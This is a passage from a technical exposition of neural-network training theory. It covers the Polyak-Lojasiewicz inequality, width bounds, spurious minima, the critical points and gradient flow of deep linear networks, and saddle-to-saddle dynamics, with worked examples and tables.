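up to logarithms, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start. If λ₀ and μ are both halved, the required width rises about a thousandfold with one hidden layer and four-millionfold with three. Adding a training example can only lower λ₀, and two identical inputs make it zero, so the requirement grows faster with the data than the factor n suggests. Later work has improved these bounds. Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, cite a width of order n^(3/2) as the weakest requirement they know of. For the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, that is about 15 million units per layer. With 784 pixels per image, the first layer alone would have more than 11 billion weights.

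A nearly constant kernel is sufficient but not necessary for fast convergence. If a very wide network applies a nonlinear function to its output, K can still change substantially during training. The inequality holds as long as the slope of that function stays above some ρ > 0, but its constant is multiplied by ρ². *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) lets the constant change during training. For two-layer linear networks, it bounds the constant at each step in terms of the starting weights and the current loss, which removes the need for infinite width and suggests a better step size.

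Liu and colleagues also consider networks with slightly too few parameters to fit the data exactly. They suggest that the inequality may hold wherever the loss is above some ε, which would guarantee fast descent until the loss reaches ε, but not below it. This would be enough in practice, since training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, but they assume the property and do not derive it for any network.

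### A narrow network with many input dimensions

Chatterjee applies his criterion to networks whose width does not grow with the data. His theorem requires smooth, strictly increasing activations with σ(0) = 0 and n linearly independent input vectors, so the input dimension must be at least n. Training must also start with first-layer weights and biases of zero, positive weights in the other hidden layers, and large positive weights in the output layer.

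This starting point differs from the critical point at the beginning of the section because only the first layer and the biases are zero. The network outputs 0 for every input, so the initial loss is the mean of the squared answers, whatever the later weights are. The derivative of the output with respect to a first-layer weight is an input coordinate times a product of later weights and activation slopes. If the later weights are positive, the terms that make up this product cannot cancel. If the inputs are also linearly independent, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive throughout a ball around the starting point. Multiplying the output weights by 10 multiplies the resulting lower bound on α by about 100 and leaves f(x₀) unchanged. The condition 4f(x₀) < r²α(x₀, r) therefore always holds when the output weights are large enough.

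In Chatterjee's experiments, this starting point also made training considerably faster than standard random starts at the same small width. But the assumption on the inputs is restrictive, since at most 784 MNIST images can be linearly independent. Chatterjee states that the theorem does not cover the usual case, in which there are many more examples than input dimensions.

### Keeping a noisy run inside the ball

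Noise can push SGD out of the ball, so its guarantees hold only with high probability. An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, extend Chatterjee's criterion to SGD with a constant step size. They assume that the mean squared noise is at most a constant times the current loss, so the noise shrinks to zero as the loss does. They also assume that the loss is at least some M₀ > 0 on the part of the ball within distance 1 of its edge.

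To escape, a run must either jump farther than 1 in a single step or land in the shell, where the loss is at least M₀. Among the runs still inside, the expected loss shrinks by a constant factor per step. The probabilities of both events also decay geometrically, with a slower rate for the jumps. The total probability of escape is therefore small if the initial loss is small. For every δ > 0 there is a loss level such that starting below it leads to an exact fit with probability at least 1 − δ.

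An and Lu give examples of finite-width networks that satisfy their assumptions, but the condition on the shell excludes many others. For example, the exact fits of the two-weight network form the hyperbola xy = 1, whose branches run to infinity. If the inner ball contains an exact fit, the branch through it must cross the shell, and the loss is zero where it crosses. An and Lu also show that if the noise is bounded but does not fade with the loss, convergence inside the ball can fail even when the steps shrink.

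Liu and colleagues' theorem for SGD does not require the shell condition, but it assumes that the inequality holds on a ball whose radius is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the probability of failure. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% makes the radius ten times as large, which raises the width bound for a network with one hidden layer by a factor of 10⁸.

### A few spare units

Networks in real use have far fewer units than these theorems require. Safran and colleagues studied students with only slightly more units than the teacher. When both networks have k units, every eigenvalue of the Hessian at each global minimum is at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, so the loss is strongly convex nearby and satisfies the PL inequality there. If the student has even one extra unit, the inequality fails in every neighbourhood of every global minimum at which no student unit has a zero weight vector.

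The smallest case shows why. Let the teacher be a single ReLU unit with a weight vector v of length 1, and let the student have two units. Two copies of v/2 fit the teacher exactly. Now tilt them in opposite directions, to v/2 + εu and v/2 − εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The sum of the two units still equals the teacher's output except on inputs nearly perpendicular to v, where only one of them is active. Such inputs make up a fraction of order ε, and the error on them is of order ε, so the loss is of order ε³ and the gradient of order ε². Working out the integrals gives

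f ≈ (8/3π)ε³ and ½‖∇f‖²/f ≈ (6/π)ε.

The ratio tends to zero as ε does, so no positive μ works. The gradient norm shrinks like the loss to the power 2/3, so the Łojasiewicz exponent at this minimum is at least 2/3, which is the exponent for |x|³. Exponential convergence is therefore no longer guaranteed.

This does not contradict the theorem for wide networks, which concerns a finite number of examples. An average over all Gaussian inputs amounts to infinitely many equations, and no finite network has a non-singular kernel for those. Safran and colleagues also show that the bad directions are rare. The loss fails to curve upwards only when the tilts of the units nearly cancel.

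Even so, spare units make training easier. Safran and Shamir, in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017), proved that the loss has spurious minima when student and teacher both have between 6 and 20 units. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended at one. They found far fewer with one extra student unit and none with two or more, in experiments with up to 20 units.

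The 2020 paper offers a partial explanation. Splitting one unit w into two units αw and (1 − α)w leaves the output unchanged, so a global minimum remains a global minimum. Safran and colleagues prove that at a spurious minimum, at least one unit can be split so that the point becomes a saddle, if the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. They ran gradient descent 500 times from random starts for each k from 6 to 100, and every spurious minimum they found met this condition. At these minima, splitting any unit produced a saddle. The argument covers only minima that come from the smaller network, and the larger network could have new ones.

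### Spurious minima in wide networks

For ReLU networks, spurious minima are easy to construct at any width. For example, two ReLU units can exactly fit three training examples with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1, since |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). But if a network of any width has biases so large that every hidden unit is active on all three inputs, it computes a straight line on the data. The best such line is the constant ⅔, with loss ⅓. When the network computes this line, small changes to the weights leave every unit active, so they produce only other straight lines, none of which has a lower loss. These weights are therefore a spurious local minimum, and there are infinitely many like it.

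*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves that spurious local minima exist for ReLU-type activations whenever a linear model cannot fit the data exactly, as with most datasets. The proof keeps the data on the straight parts of the activation functions. The paper also gives a small network and a dataset on which many other activations, including sigmoid and tanh, lead to a spurious minimum even though an exact fit exists. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) uses the same idea as the ReLU proof to construct minima that are spurious for generic target values, whatever the network's depth and widths.

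Width alone does not remove all spurious minima in sigmoid networks, even though the sigmoid has no linear part. Nguyen and Hein showed in 2017 that almost every local minimum is global in networks with a layer that has more units than there are training examples, and they conjectured that every local minimum is. Petzka and Sminchisescu disproved the conjecture for arbitrarily wide sigmoid networks in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2021).

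Petzka and Sminchisescu illustrate the minima they construct with the function x²(1 − y²). Every point with x = 0 and |y| < 1 is a local minimum with value 0. The function stays at 0 along the line x = 0, and beyond |y| = 1 it takes negative values on both sides of the line. Moving along the line is therefore an exit to lower values that never requires going uphill. Gradient flow from (0.1, 0) misses this exit because it moves straight to (0, 0) and stops. Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that if a sigmoid network has such a wide layer and no bottleneck after it, every spurious minimum belongs to a connected set with an exit of this type. They expect the noise in SGD to bring training to the exit eventually. They conclude that a proof of convergence to a global minimum cannot rest on the shape of the loss alone. It must also use the starting point, the noise or properties of the data, as theorems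 about a ball around a particular starting point do.

### Measured constants

Few researchers have measured the PL ratio ½‖∇f‖²/(f − f*) in training runs. *From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) tracked it for networks with four hidden layers that learned to tell the digits 3 and 8 apart. The training set had 11,982 images, and each run took 250 steps of full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss. The table gives the smallest ratio between steps 20 and 200.

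| Width | Step size | Smallest ratio | Distance from start | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 5.1 | 0.15 | 0.066 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 7.1 | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.17 | 0.049 |
| 1024 | 0.001 | 4.6 | 1.87 | 0.065 |
| 1024 | 0.0005 | 14.4 | 0.16 | 0.053 |

At width 1024 with the larger step size, the parameters moved about ten times as far as in the other runs and the kernel's smallest measured eigenvalue fell by 83%, but the run still reached a similar loss. In three runs of a small convolutional network on 25,000 colour photographs, the smallest ratios were between 7.0 and 11.9.

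These numbers are weaker evidence for the PL condition than they appear. Aich and colleagues did not know the minimum loss, so they used each run's final loss instead. The ratio then measures how steeply the loss fell towards the point where the run ended, even if the loss there was still high. On the quartic 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32, a run that converges to the spurious minimum at x = 1, where the loss is 27, would give a ratio of about 36. Aich and colleagues therefore measured the local Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent ½ at the end point, and using the final loss can only make the ratio larger than the true one.

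Their theorem does not fill the gap, because it assumes that the kernel starts out positive, that it changes slowly, and that the run stays in the region. The kernel bound also accounts for little of the measured speed. At width 512 they report a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.06, computed from 100 of the images and divided by 100. For all 11,982 images the corresponding eigenvalue is at most about 0.0005, because adding examples cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue before division, and the divisor is about 120 times as large. The measured ratio of 6.9 is more than 10,000 times as large as this eigenvalue. The error F − b evidently lies mostly in directions where the kernel is large, which is the case Robin and colleagues' approach covers.

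Islamov and colleagues found much smaller ratios. They trained a three-layer LSTM, a recurrent network for text, on the language datasets Wikitext-2 and Penn Treebank, and used a late iterate in place of the minimiser. For the PL inequality to hold along the run, μ would have to be of order 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. With a step size of 1, the theorem would guarantee a tenfold reduction of the excess loss only after 23 to 230 million steps, far slower than the training they observed. Since the late iterate's loss is no lower than f*, the true constant could be even smaller.

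The value of μ depends on the scale of the loss and of the parameters, so the LSTM's constant is not directly comparable with those of the image networks. As in the x² + 3sin²x example, μ also reflects the worst moment of the run. Early in training, the LSTM's negative gradient pointed away from the run's endpoint. On another problem, learning to separate two classes with a half-space, Islamov and colleagues saw the gradient vanish while the loss was still high, which rules out every positive μ.

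"Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization" proposes an alternative to the PL condition that allows saddles and spurious minima. The paper proves that this condition holds on bounded sets for a two-layer ReLU classifier of any width with an L2 penalty, and its measurements support the condition for several larger architectures. The convergence guarantee is weaker than the one the PL condition gives.

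## Deep linear networks: many minima, many saddles, no spurious minimum

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions between them. It can represent only linear maps, but its training loss is not convex because the matrices multiply one another. Mathematicians have classified all the critical points of this loss, so we can see exactly where the PL inequality fails and ask whether gradient descent ends up there.

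### Two weights

The smallest case is the two-weight network of the earlier sections. With a and b for its weights, the loss is

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The minima of f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² form the two branches of the hyperbola ab = 1, and the only other critical point is a strict saddle at the origin. The PL ratio ½‖∇f‖²/f is a² + b², the squared distance from the origin. It is at least 2 at every minimum, because a² + b² ≥ 2ab = 2 there. The PL condition holds with constant μ everywhere outside the disc of radius √μ around the origin.

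Whether a run enters that disc depends on the imbalance D = a² − b², which gradient flow conserves. Along the flow, a′ = b(1 − ab) and b′ = a(1 − ab), so a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab) and D stays constant. Since a² + b² ≥ |D|, the PL ratio stays at or above |D|, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2|D|t).

The product w = ab satisfies w′ = (1 − w)(a² + b²), and a² + b² = √(D² + 4w²), so w′ depends only on w and D. If D is not zero, w moves steadily towards 1 from any starting value. The ratio a² + b² falls to |D| only when w = 0, which happens only if w starts at or below zero. Starting from (1, −0.9), for example, D is 0.19. The ratio falls from 1.81 to 0.19 as the path passes through (0.44, 0), then climbs to 2.01 at the minimum (1.05, 0.95). Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, derive the end point for a general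 target. For target 1, it is given by a² = ½(D + √(D² + 4)) and b = 1/a.

If D = 0, the path runs along one of the two diagonals. The flow converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) if it starts with a = b ≠ 0, and to the origin if it starts with a = −b. The flow therefore fails to reach a minimum only when it starts on the line a = −b, which also separates the two branches of minima. The points (1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1) are only 0.14 apart but lie on opposite sides of this line, and the flow from the second ends at (−0.95, −1.05), 2.83 away from where the flow from the first ends. This cannot happen for a function that satisfies the global PL condition, because its minima are connected and the end point of the flow depends continuously on the starting point.

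Adding a second hidden unit connects the two branches of minima. The loss becomes ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)². If (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) both equal (cos θ, sin θ), the loss stays at zero as θ runs from 0 to π and the weights move from one branch to the other. The global condition still fails because the origin is still a saddle and the set of minima now has a hole. As θ runs from 0 to 2π, the weights trace a loop of minima that cannot shrink to a point within the set, because (a₁, a₂) would have to pass through (0, 0), where the loss is ½.

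### A criterion that accepts one start and rejects another

We can check Chatterjee's criterion from the previous section, 4f(x₀) < r²α(x₀, r), by hand here, because α(x₀, r) is twice the squared distance from the origin to the ball of radius r around x₀.

At (2, 0.25) the loss is 0.125, so the left side of the criterion is 0.5. This starting point is 2.016 from the origin, so a ball of radius r = 1 around it comes within 1.016 of the origin. That makes the right side about 2.06, and the criterion holds. Gradient flow from this start ends at (2.04, 0.49), which is 0.24 away and well inside the ball.

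At (0.1, 0.1) the left side of the criterion is 1.96. The saddle at the origin is 0.141 away, so α is 0 for any ball of at least that radius. For smaller balls, the right side is largest when the radius is half that distance, where it equals 0.00005. The criterion therefore fails by a factor of about 39,000, yet gradient flow from this point converges to (1, 1).

Half the distance to the origin is the best radius for every start, and with this choice the criterion simplifies to

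4|ab − 1| < a² + b².

On the diagonal a = b > 0 it holds for a between 0.82 and 1.41, the same range as for the double well.

The argument fails at (0.1, 0.1) because of points that the path never visits. The product ab starts at 0.01 and only grows, so the PL ratio starts at 0.02 and also only grows. With μ = 0.02, the length bound √(2f/μ) is 7, but the path travels only 1.27. A ball of radius 7 contains the saddle, so any argument that needs the inequality on the whole ball fails. The conserved quantity gives more precise information because it restricts the path to a curve.

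### All the critical points

Consider a network with N weight matrices and d outputs, and let W = W_N⋯W₁ be their product. Suppose that there are at least d inputs, that every hidden layer has at least d units, and that no input feature is a linear combination of the others on the training data. A linear change of coordinates in the first and last layers then turns the squared loss into

f = ½‖Σ − W‖²

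plus a constant that no choice of weights can alter. Here Σ is a diagonal matrix computed from the data, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the diagonal entries σ₁, …, σ_d are singular values, which measure the strengths of d separate relations between inputs and outputs. For almost all data they are positive and distinct, so number them from largest to smallest. The two-weight network is the case N = 2, d = 1 and σ₁ = 1.

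Wendin and Altafini treat the new loss as equivalent to the original, which is correct for the critical points, since their losses and types stay the same. But the gradient flow is different unless XXᵀ is the identity, where the columns of X are the training inputs. A change of coordinates can send the flow to another minimum, as the example (y − x²)² showed.

At a critical point, W is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is either 0 or the matching σᵢ. The proof is short if there are also d inputs, so that Σ is square.

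1. Setting the gradient with respect to W₁ to zero gives (W_N⋯W₂)ᵀ(Σ − W) = 0. Multiplying on the left by W₁ᵀ gives Wᵀ(Σ − W) = 0, or WᵀΣ = WᵀW.
2. In the same way, the gradient with respect to W_N gives ΣWᵀ = WWᵀ.
3. The matrices WᵀW and WWᵀ are symmetric, so WᵀΣ = ΣW and ΣWᵀ = WΣ. It follows that Σ²W = ΣWᵀΣ = WΣ².
4. A matrix that commutes with a diagonal matrix whose entries are all different is itself diagonal. So W is diagonal, and the equation in step 1 becomes wᵢ(σᵢ − wᵢ) = 0 for each entry.

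In other words, at every critical point the network has learned some of the singular values exactly and the others not at all. Let sᵢ be 1 if it has learned σᵢ and 0 if not. The loss is then

½ Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)σᵢ².

*A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (Chitour, Liao and Couillet, 2018) derives this list for any depth. Each subset of singular values occurs at some critical point, so there are 2^d levels, provided that no two subsets have the same sum of squares. A network with ten outputs usually has 1,024 levels. Singular values 5, 4 and 3 give only seven, because 5² = 4² + 3².

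For example, a target with two inputs and two outputs that triples the first input and copies the second has σ = (3, 1).

| Learned | Product W | Loss | With one hidden layer | With two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | diag(0, 0) | 5 | strict saddle | strict and non-strict saddles |
| only σ₂ = 1 | diag(0, 1) | 4.5 | strict saddles | strict saddles |
| only σ₁ = 3 | diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | strict saddles | strict and non-strict saddles |
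| both | diag(3, 1) | 0 | global minima | global minima |

A point can have the same product as a critical point without being critical itself. In the two-weight network, every point (a, 0) has product 0, as the saddle does, but the gradient norm there is |a|, which is nonzero unless a = 0.

If the network has learned at least one singular value, the critical points at that level form an unbounded set. Multiplying W₁ by any p ≠ 0 and dividing W₂ by p leaves the product unchanged and the gradient zero, and p can be arbitrarily large. Wendin and Altafini state that all 2^d levels are unbounded, but their two-weight example is an exception, since its only critical point with loss ½ is the origin. The origin is also the only critical point at the highest level of any network with one hidden layer and equally many inputs and outputs. With more hidden layers, the highest level is unbounded, because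 W₁ can be anything if all the other matrices are zero.

### Why no minimum is spurious

Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer has no spurious minimum, and Kawaguchi extended this to any depth in 2016. Kawaguchi's theorem, as quoted in *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019), states that every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. Kawaguchi assumed distinct singular values and outputs that depend on the inputs in d independent ways. Bah and colleagues' analysis needs neither assumption.

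With one hidden layer, we can write down the direction in which the loss falls. Bah and colleagues show that if the network has not learned σᵢ, the hidden layer has a direction that at least one of the two matrices does not use. We add a connection of strength t/κ from the i-th input to this hidden direction, and one of strength tκ from there to the i-th output. The product gains t² in its missing entry, which lowers the loss by about σᵢt². If the other matrix does use the hidden direction, the change also disturbs what the network has already learned, which raises the loss by an amount proportional to t²κ² or t²/κ². We can make this increase as small as we like by choosing κ suitably. The loss therefore falls like t², so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and every saddle is strict.

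The squared loss has no spurious minimum even if a hidden layer has fewer than d units. Such a layer only limits how many singular values the network can learn. In the example with σ = (3, 1), a network with a single hidden unit cannot learn both, so its global minima have loss 0.5. The critical points with loss 4.5 are still saddles. For other convex losses, Wendin and Altafini report that there are no spurious minima if the hidden layers are at least as wide as either the input or the output layer, and that narrower layers can create them.

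### How depth produces non-strict saddles

A network with three weights has the loss

f(a, b, c) = ½(abc − 1)².

Each partial derivative is abc − 1 times the product of two weights. The critical points with non-zero loss are therefore the points where at least two weights are zero. These points form the three coordinate axes, and all of them are saddles with loss ½. At (a, 0, 0) with a ≠ 0, small changes β and γ in the last two weights change the loss by about −aβγ. The Hessian there has eigenvalues |a|, 0 and −|a|, so the saddle is strict. At the origin, the loss changes only if all three weights change, and then by about −αβγ. The Hessian there is zero, so the saddle is not strict.

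The strict saddles on the axes approach the non-strict saddle at the origin as a goes to zero. Their negative eigenvalue is −|a|, so saddles close to the origin are strict but have only weak negative curvature.

The same thing happens in wider networks whenever recovering a missing singular value requires changing at least three matrices at once. Take σ = (3, 1) with W₁ = diag(3, 0) and W₂ = W₃ = diag(1, 0). The second diagonal entries of the three matrices form a three-weight network at its origin, so the loss cannot fall faster than the cube of the distance from this point, and the saddle is non-strict. If W₁ is diag(3, 2) instead, the point is still critical, but the saddle is strict because the second diagonal entry of W₁ is already non-zero and only W₂ and W₃ have to change.

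Levels at which the network has skipped a larger singular value for a smaller one contain only strict saddles, at any depth. With σ = (3, 1), suppose that the network has learned only the 1, so that the loss is 4.5. The product then has one component of strength 1, which links the second input to the second output. Turning this component by an angle φ towards the first input and the first output changes the loss to

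4.5 − 2 sin²φ.

The loss falls at second order in φ because the component begins to fit the stronger relation. The first and last matrices can do the rotation by themselves, so adding layers between them makes no difference.

Achour and colleagues turned these observations into a complete classification, which Wendin and Altafini summarise. A saddle can be non-strict only if the network has learned exactly the r largest singular values for some r < d. W is then the best approximation to Σ among matrices of rank r, where the rank is the number of non-zero singular values. Such a saddle is always non-strict if at least three of the weight matrices have rank exactly r. Earlier tests covered fewer cases. Kawaguchi proved that a saddle is strict if the product of the matrices between the first and the last has the largest rank the widths allow. For three weights, this test identifies (0, b, 0)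 as strict but does not settle (a, 0, 0).

### Where gradient flow ends

The loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial and hence analytic, so the finite-length theorem for the local inequality shows that every bounded path converges to a single critical point. For deep linear networks boundedness follows from a conservation law. Gradient flow keeps each of the matrices

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ

constant, which is the general form of the constant a² − b².

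The proof first bounds the product W, using the fact that the loss never rises. Taking the trace of the conserved matrices shows that the squared norms of any two layers differ by a constant, so either all the layers stay bounded or all of them grow together. Large matrices can still have a small product. For example, diag(0, T) times diag(T, 0) is zero for every T. But the conserved matrix for this pair is diag(−T², T²), which changes with T, so no path can follow such pairs as T grows. Bah and colleagues make this precise by bounding the norm of each layer by a constant times ‖W‖^(1/N) plus another constant.

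The argument requires the loss to control the whole product, so XXᵀ must be invertible. In Josz and Li's matrix-completion example, which has a spurious minimum at infinity, the loss does not control the whole product. The example has two factors and the same kind of conservation law, but its loss does not depend on the missing entry x₁y₂, which equals −T² along the path to that minimum.

Convergence to a critical point does not rule out convergence to a saddle. A random start has probability zero of leading to any given strict saddle, but the saddles form continua, and uncountably many sets of probability zero can together cover everything. Bah and colleagues reduce the problem to countably many sets of starting points, each of measure zero, so their union also has measure zero. Chitour and colleagues instead use the geometry of each level. With one hidden layer, the zero eigenvalues of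 the Hessian at a saddle correspond exactly to directions along the level. In every other direction the flow approaches or leaves the level at an exponential rate, and it leaves in at least one.

For networks with one hidden layer, every saddle is strict, and both papers conclude that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. Bah and colleagues prove this under weaker conditions on the data and the layer widths.

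For deeper networks the same reasoning excludes only the strict saddles. Bah and colleagues prove that from almost every start the product converges to the best approximation of some rank k, where k depends on the start and may be smaller than the largest possible rank. With σ = (3, 1) this excludes a loss of 4.5 but not a loss of 5 or 0.5. Chitour and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that almost every start leads to a global minimum at any depth. Eftekhari (*Training Linear Neural Networks*, 2020) noted that the theorem by Bah and colleagues still allows the flow to end at a point such as the zero matrix. Eftekhari proved convergence to a global minimum for networks that have a layer with a single neuron, under conditions that include uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a balanced start, in which all the conserved matrices are zero, and called the extension to all linear networks a challenging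 open problem.

The conservation law settles some of these cases. If every layer has one unit, a saddle has at least two zero weights. The differences between squared weights are constant, so a path can end at such a saddle only if two weights had equal squares at the start, which has probability zero for a random start. Gradient flow therefore reaches a global minimum from almost every start at any depth, including depths at which some saddles are non-strict. In wider networks, a path can end where all weights are zero only if it started balanced, which also has probability zero. The argument does not extend to saddles at which the network has learned some singular values, since the weights there are not all zero and the conserved matrices can take many values.

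### How fast the loss falls

Every run that converges to a global minimum eventually does so exponentially fast. At such a point W has rank d, so W_N⋯W₂ does too. Changes in W₁ alone can then move the outputs in any direction that matters, and the PL inequality holds nearby with a positive constant.

Farther away, the constant depends on the weights and can be very small. For three weights a, b and c, the PL ratio is a²b² + b²c² + c²a², which is zero on all three axes, not just at the origin. If all N weights of a network with one unit per layer equal 0.1, the ratio is 0.02 for two weights, 0.0003 for three and 10⁻¹⁷ for ten.

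Imbalance keeps the ratio away from zero in deeper networks too. If c² is strictly smaller than a² and b² at the start, the ratio never falls below (a² − c²)(b² − c²), which is positive and constant along the path. Wendin and Altafini give a different condition, that a² − b² and b² − c² are both non-zero, but this does not always keep the ratio away from zero. From (a, b, c) = (−½, 1, ½), the differences are −¾ and ¾, but the flow keeps a = −c while both shrink to zero, and it ends at the saddle (0, 0.87, 0).

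For matrices, Chitour and colleagues prove exponential convergence to a global minimum if no hidden layer is wider than the one before it and each conserved matrix has enough positive eigenvalues. From other initializations, they guarantee convergence to a critical point at a rate of at least t^(−α), where α > 0 depends only on the dimensions. Exponential bounds of this kind depend on the product of the smallest eigenvalues of successive layers, so, as Wendin and Altafini point out, they give no rate if a hidden layer is narrower than both of its neighbours.

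### Steps of finite size

With finite steps the imbalance is no longer exactly constant. One step of gradient descent on the two-weight network changes a² − b² to

(a² − b²)(1 − η²(ab − 1)²).

The correction is of order η² and decreases as the loss does. Starting from (2, 0.25) with η = 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.4% over the whole run.

Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, use this near-conservation to prove linear convergence for networks with one hidden layer. The theorem covers any loss that is smooth and μ-strongly convex in the product W. As a function of the two matrices, such a loss generally has neither a positive global PL constant nor a finite global smoothness constant, so Xu and colleagues prove the PL and smoothness inequalities at each step, with constants that depend on the current weights. For the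 two-weight network, their local PL constant is a² + b², the ratio computed above.

The theorem requires that a certain number α₁, computed from the starting weights, is positive. For two weights it works out as

α₁ = √(D² + 4β²), where β is the larger of 0 and 1 − |ab − 1|.

This is 4.06 at (2, 0.25) and 0.02 at (0.1, 0.1), which equals the PL ratio at the start in both cases. The theorem therefore covers (0.1, 0.1), which fails Chatterjee's criterion, but it guarantees only slow progress from there. It still does not cover some starts from which gradient descent converges. At (1.5, 1.5), D and β are both zero, so α₁ is zero, but gradient descent with small steps converges to (1, 1).

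Extra width makes α₁ positive almost automatically. If the network has n inputs, d outputs and at least n + d hidden units, then at a random start W₁W₁ᵀ has rank n, W₂ᵀW₂ has rank d, and their difference has n positive and d negative eigenvalues. These eigenvalues play the same role as |a² − b²|. As long as the difference stays nearly constant, neither matrix can lose rank, so the PL constant cannot fall to zero. For 784 inputs and 10 outputs, 794 hidden units are enough, whereas the theorems for nonlinear networks need millions per layer. The result guarantees only that α₁ is positive. For a lower bound on its size, Xu and colleagues cite a result that needs a width polynomial in n and d.

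If α₁ is positive, gradient descent converges linearly to a global minimum whenever the initial step size is below some threshold. Earlier proofs allowed only constant or shrinking step sizes, but here each step size may be up to √(1 + η₀²) times the previous one, where η₀ is the first, as long as it stays below the inverse of the local smoothness constant. With η₀ = 0.1, the step size can grow by about 0.5% per step and double in roughly 140 steps. Increasing it makes sense because Xu and colleagues' bound on the smoothness constant falls as the loss does. Near a minimum, with the best step size, each step multiplies the loss by about 1 − μ/(Kκ), where K is the smoothness constant of the loss as a function of W and κ measures how unevenly the current weights stretch its gradient. Earlier rates had κ² in place of κ. For κ = 10 and μ/K = 0.1, reducing the loss tenfold takes about 230 steps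 with the new rate and about 2,300 with the old one.

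## How saddles shape the course of training

The loss of a deep linear network has no spurious local minima, but training can still stall on the way to a global minimum. The loss stays almost constant for a long time, drops suddenly, and may then level off again. Each stall happens near a saddle, and in the simplest case an exact formula gives its length.

### One singular value at a time

Take a network with two weight matrices and the loss ½‖Σ − W₂W₁‖² of the previous section, for inputs with XXᵀ equal to the identity. Suppose that both matrices start out diagonal, like Σ. The off-diagonal entries then have zero gradient and stay at zero, so each singular value s has its own pair of weights, a and b, and its own loss ½(s − ab)². Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for weights that start equal. As in the two-weight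 network, which is the case s = 1, the flow conserves a² − b², so a and b stay equal. The product u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u), and a² + b² is now 2u, so

u′ = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows like e^(2st). Once it is close to s, the remaining gap shrinks like e^(−2st). Separating the variables gives the time that u needs to get from u₀ to a later value u:

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

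The network learns half of s in time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). If both weights start at 0.01, then u₀ = 10⁻⁴, and this time is about 1.7 for s = 3 and about 4.6 for s = 1. The table shows training from this start with σ = (3, 1), and its last column is the PL ratio ½‖∇f‖²/f.

| Time | u for s = 3 | u for s = 1 | Loss | PL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5.00 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.0007 | 4.88 | 0.07 |
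| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.002 | 3.29 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 2.97 | 0.015 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.039 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 1.88 |

The loss starts at 5, falls to about 0.5, pauses there, and then falls to 0. Both 5 and 0.5 are critical levels from the previous section. At t = 2.2 the weights are about 0.14 away from a saddle at which the network has learned the 3 but none of the 1. A smaller u₀ lengthens the pauses at both levels. With u₀ = 10⁻⁸, the half-learning times are 3.3 and 9.2, so the gap doubles from about 3 to about 6.

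The formula assumes that the weights already line up with the singular vectors of Σ, but small random weights soon do. Near the origin the product W₂W₁ is negligible and the flow is almost linear, so the part of the weights along the singular vectors for a singular value s grows like e^(st). If the random weights start at size ε, then by the time the part for the largest singular value s₁ reaches order 1, all the others have reached only order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₂ is the next largest. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove this in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. For s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and ε = 0.01, ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) is about 0.05.

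Saxe and colleagues also tested the formula on a network with 32 hidden units, trained from small random weights on 32 orthogonal input patterns. The measured curves stayed close to the predicted ones. The curves for a network with hyperbolic tangent activations did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

### What depth adds to the wait

With N weight matrices, each singular value has N weights. If they all start at ε, they stay equal, and each obeys

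a′ = a^(N−1)(s − a^N).

When a is small, the equation for two matrices is approximately a′ ≈ sa, so ln a rises at the constant rate s and the wait is about ln(1/ε)/s. For three matrices it is a′ ≈ sa², so 1/a falls from 1/ε at the constant rate s and the wait is about 1/(sε). For any N above 2, the wait is about 1/((N − 2)sε^(N−2)). The table gives exact half-learning times for s = 1.

| Weight matrices | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
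|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 | 999 |
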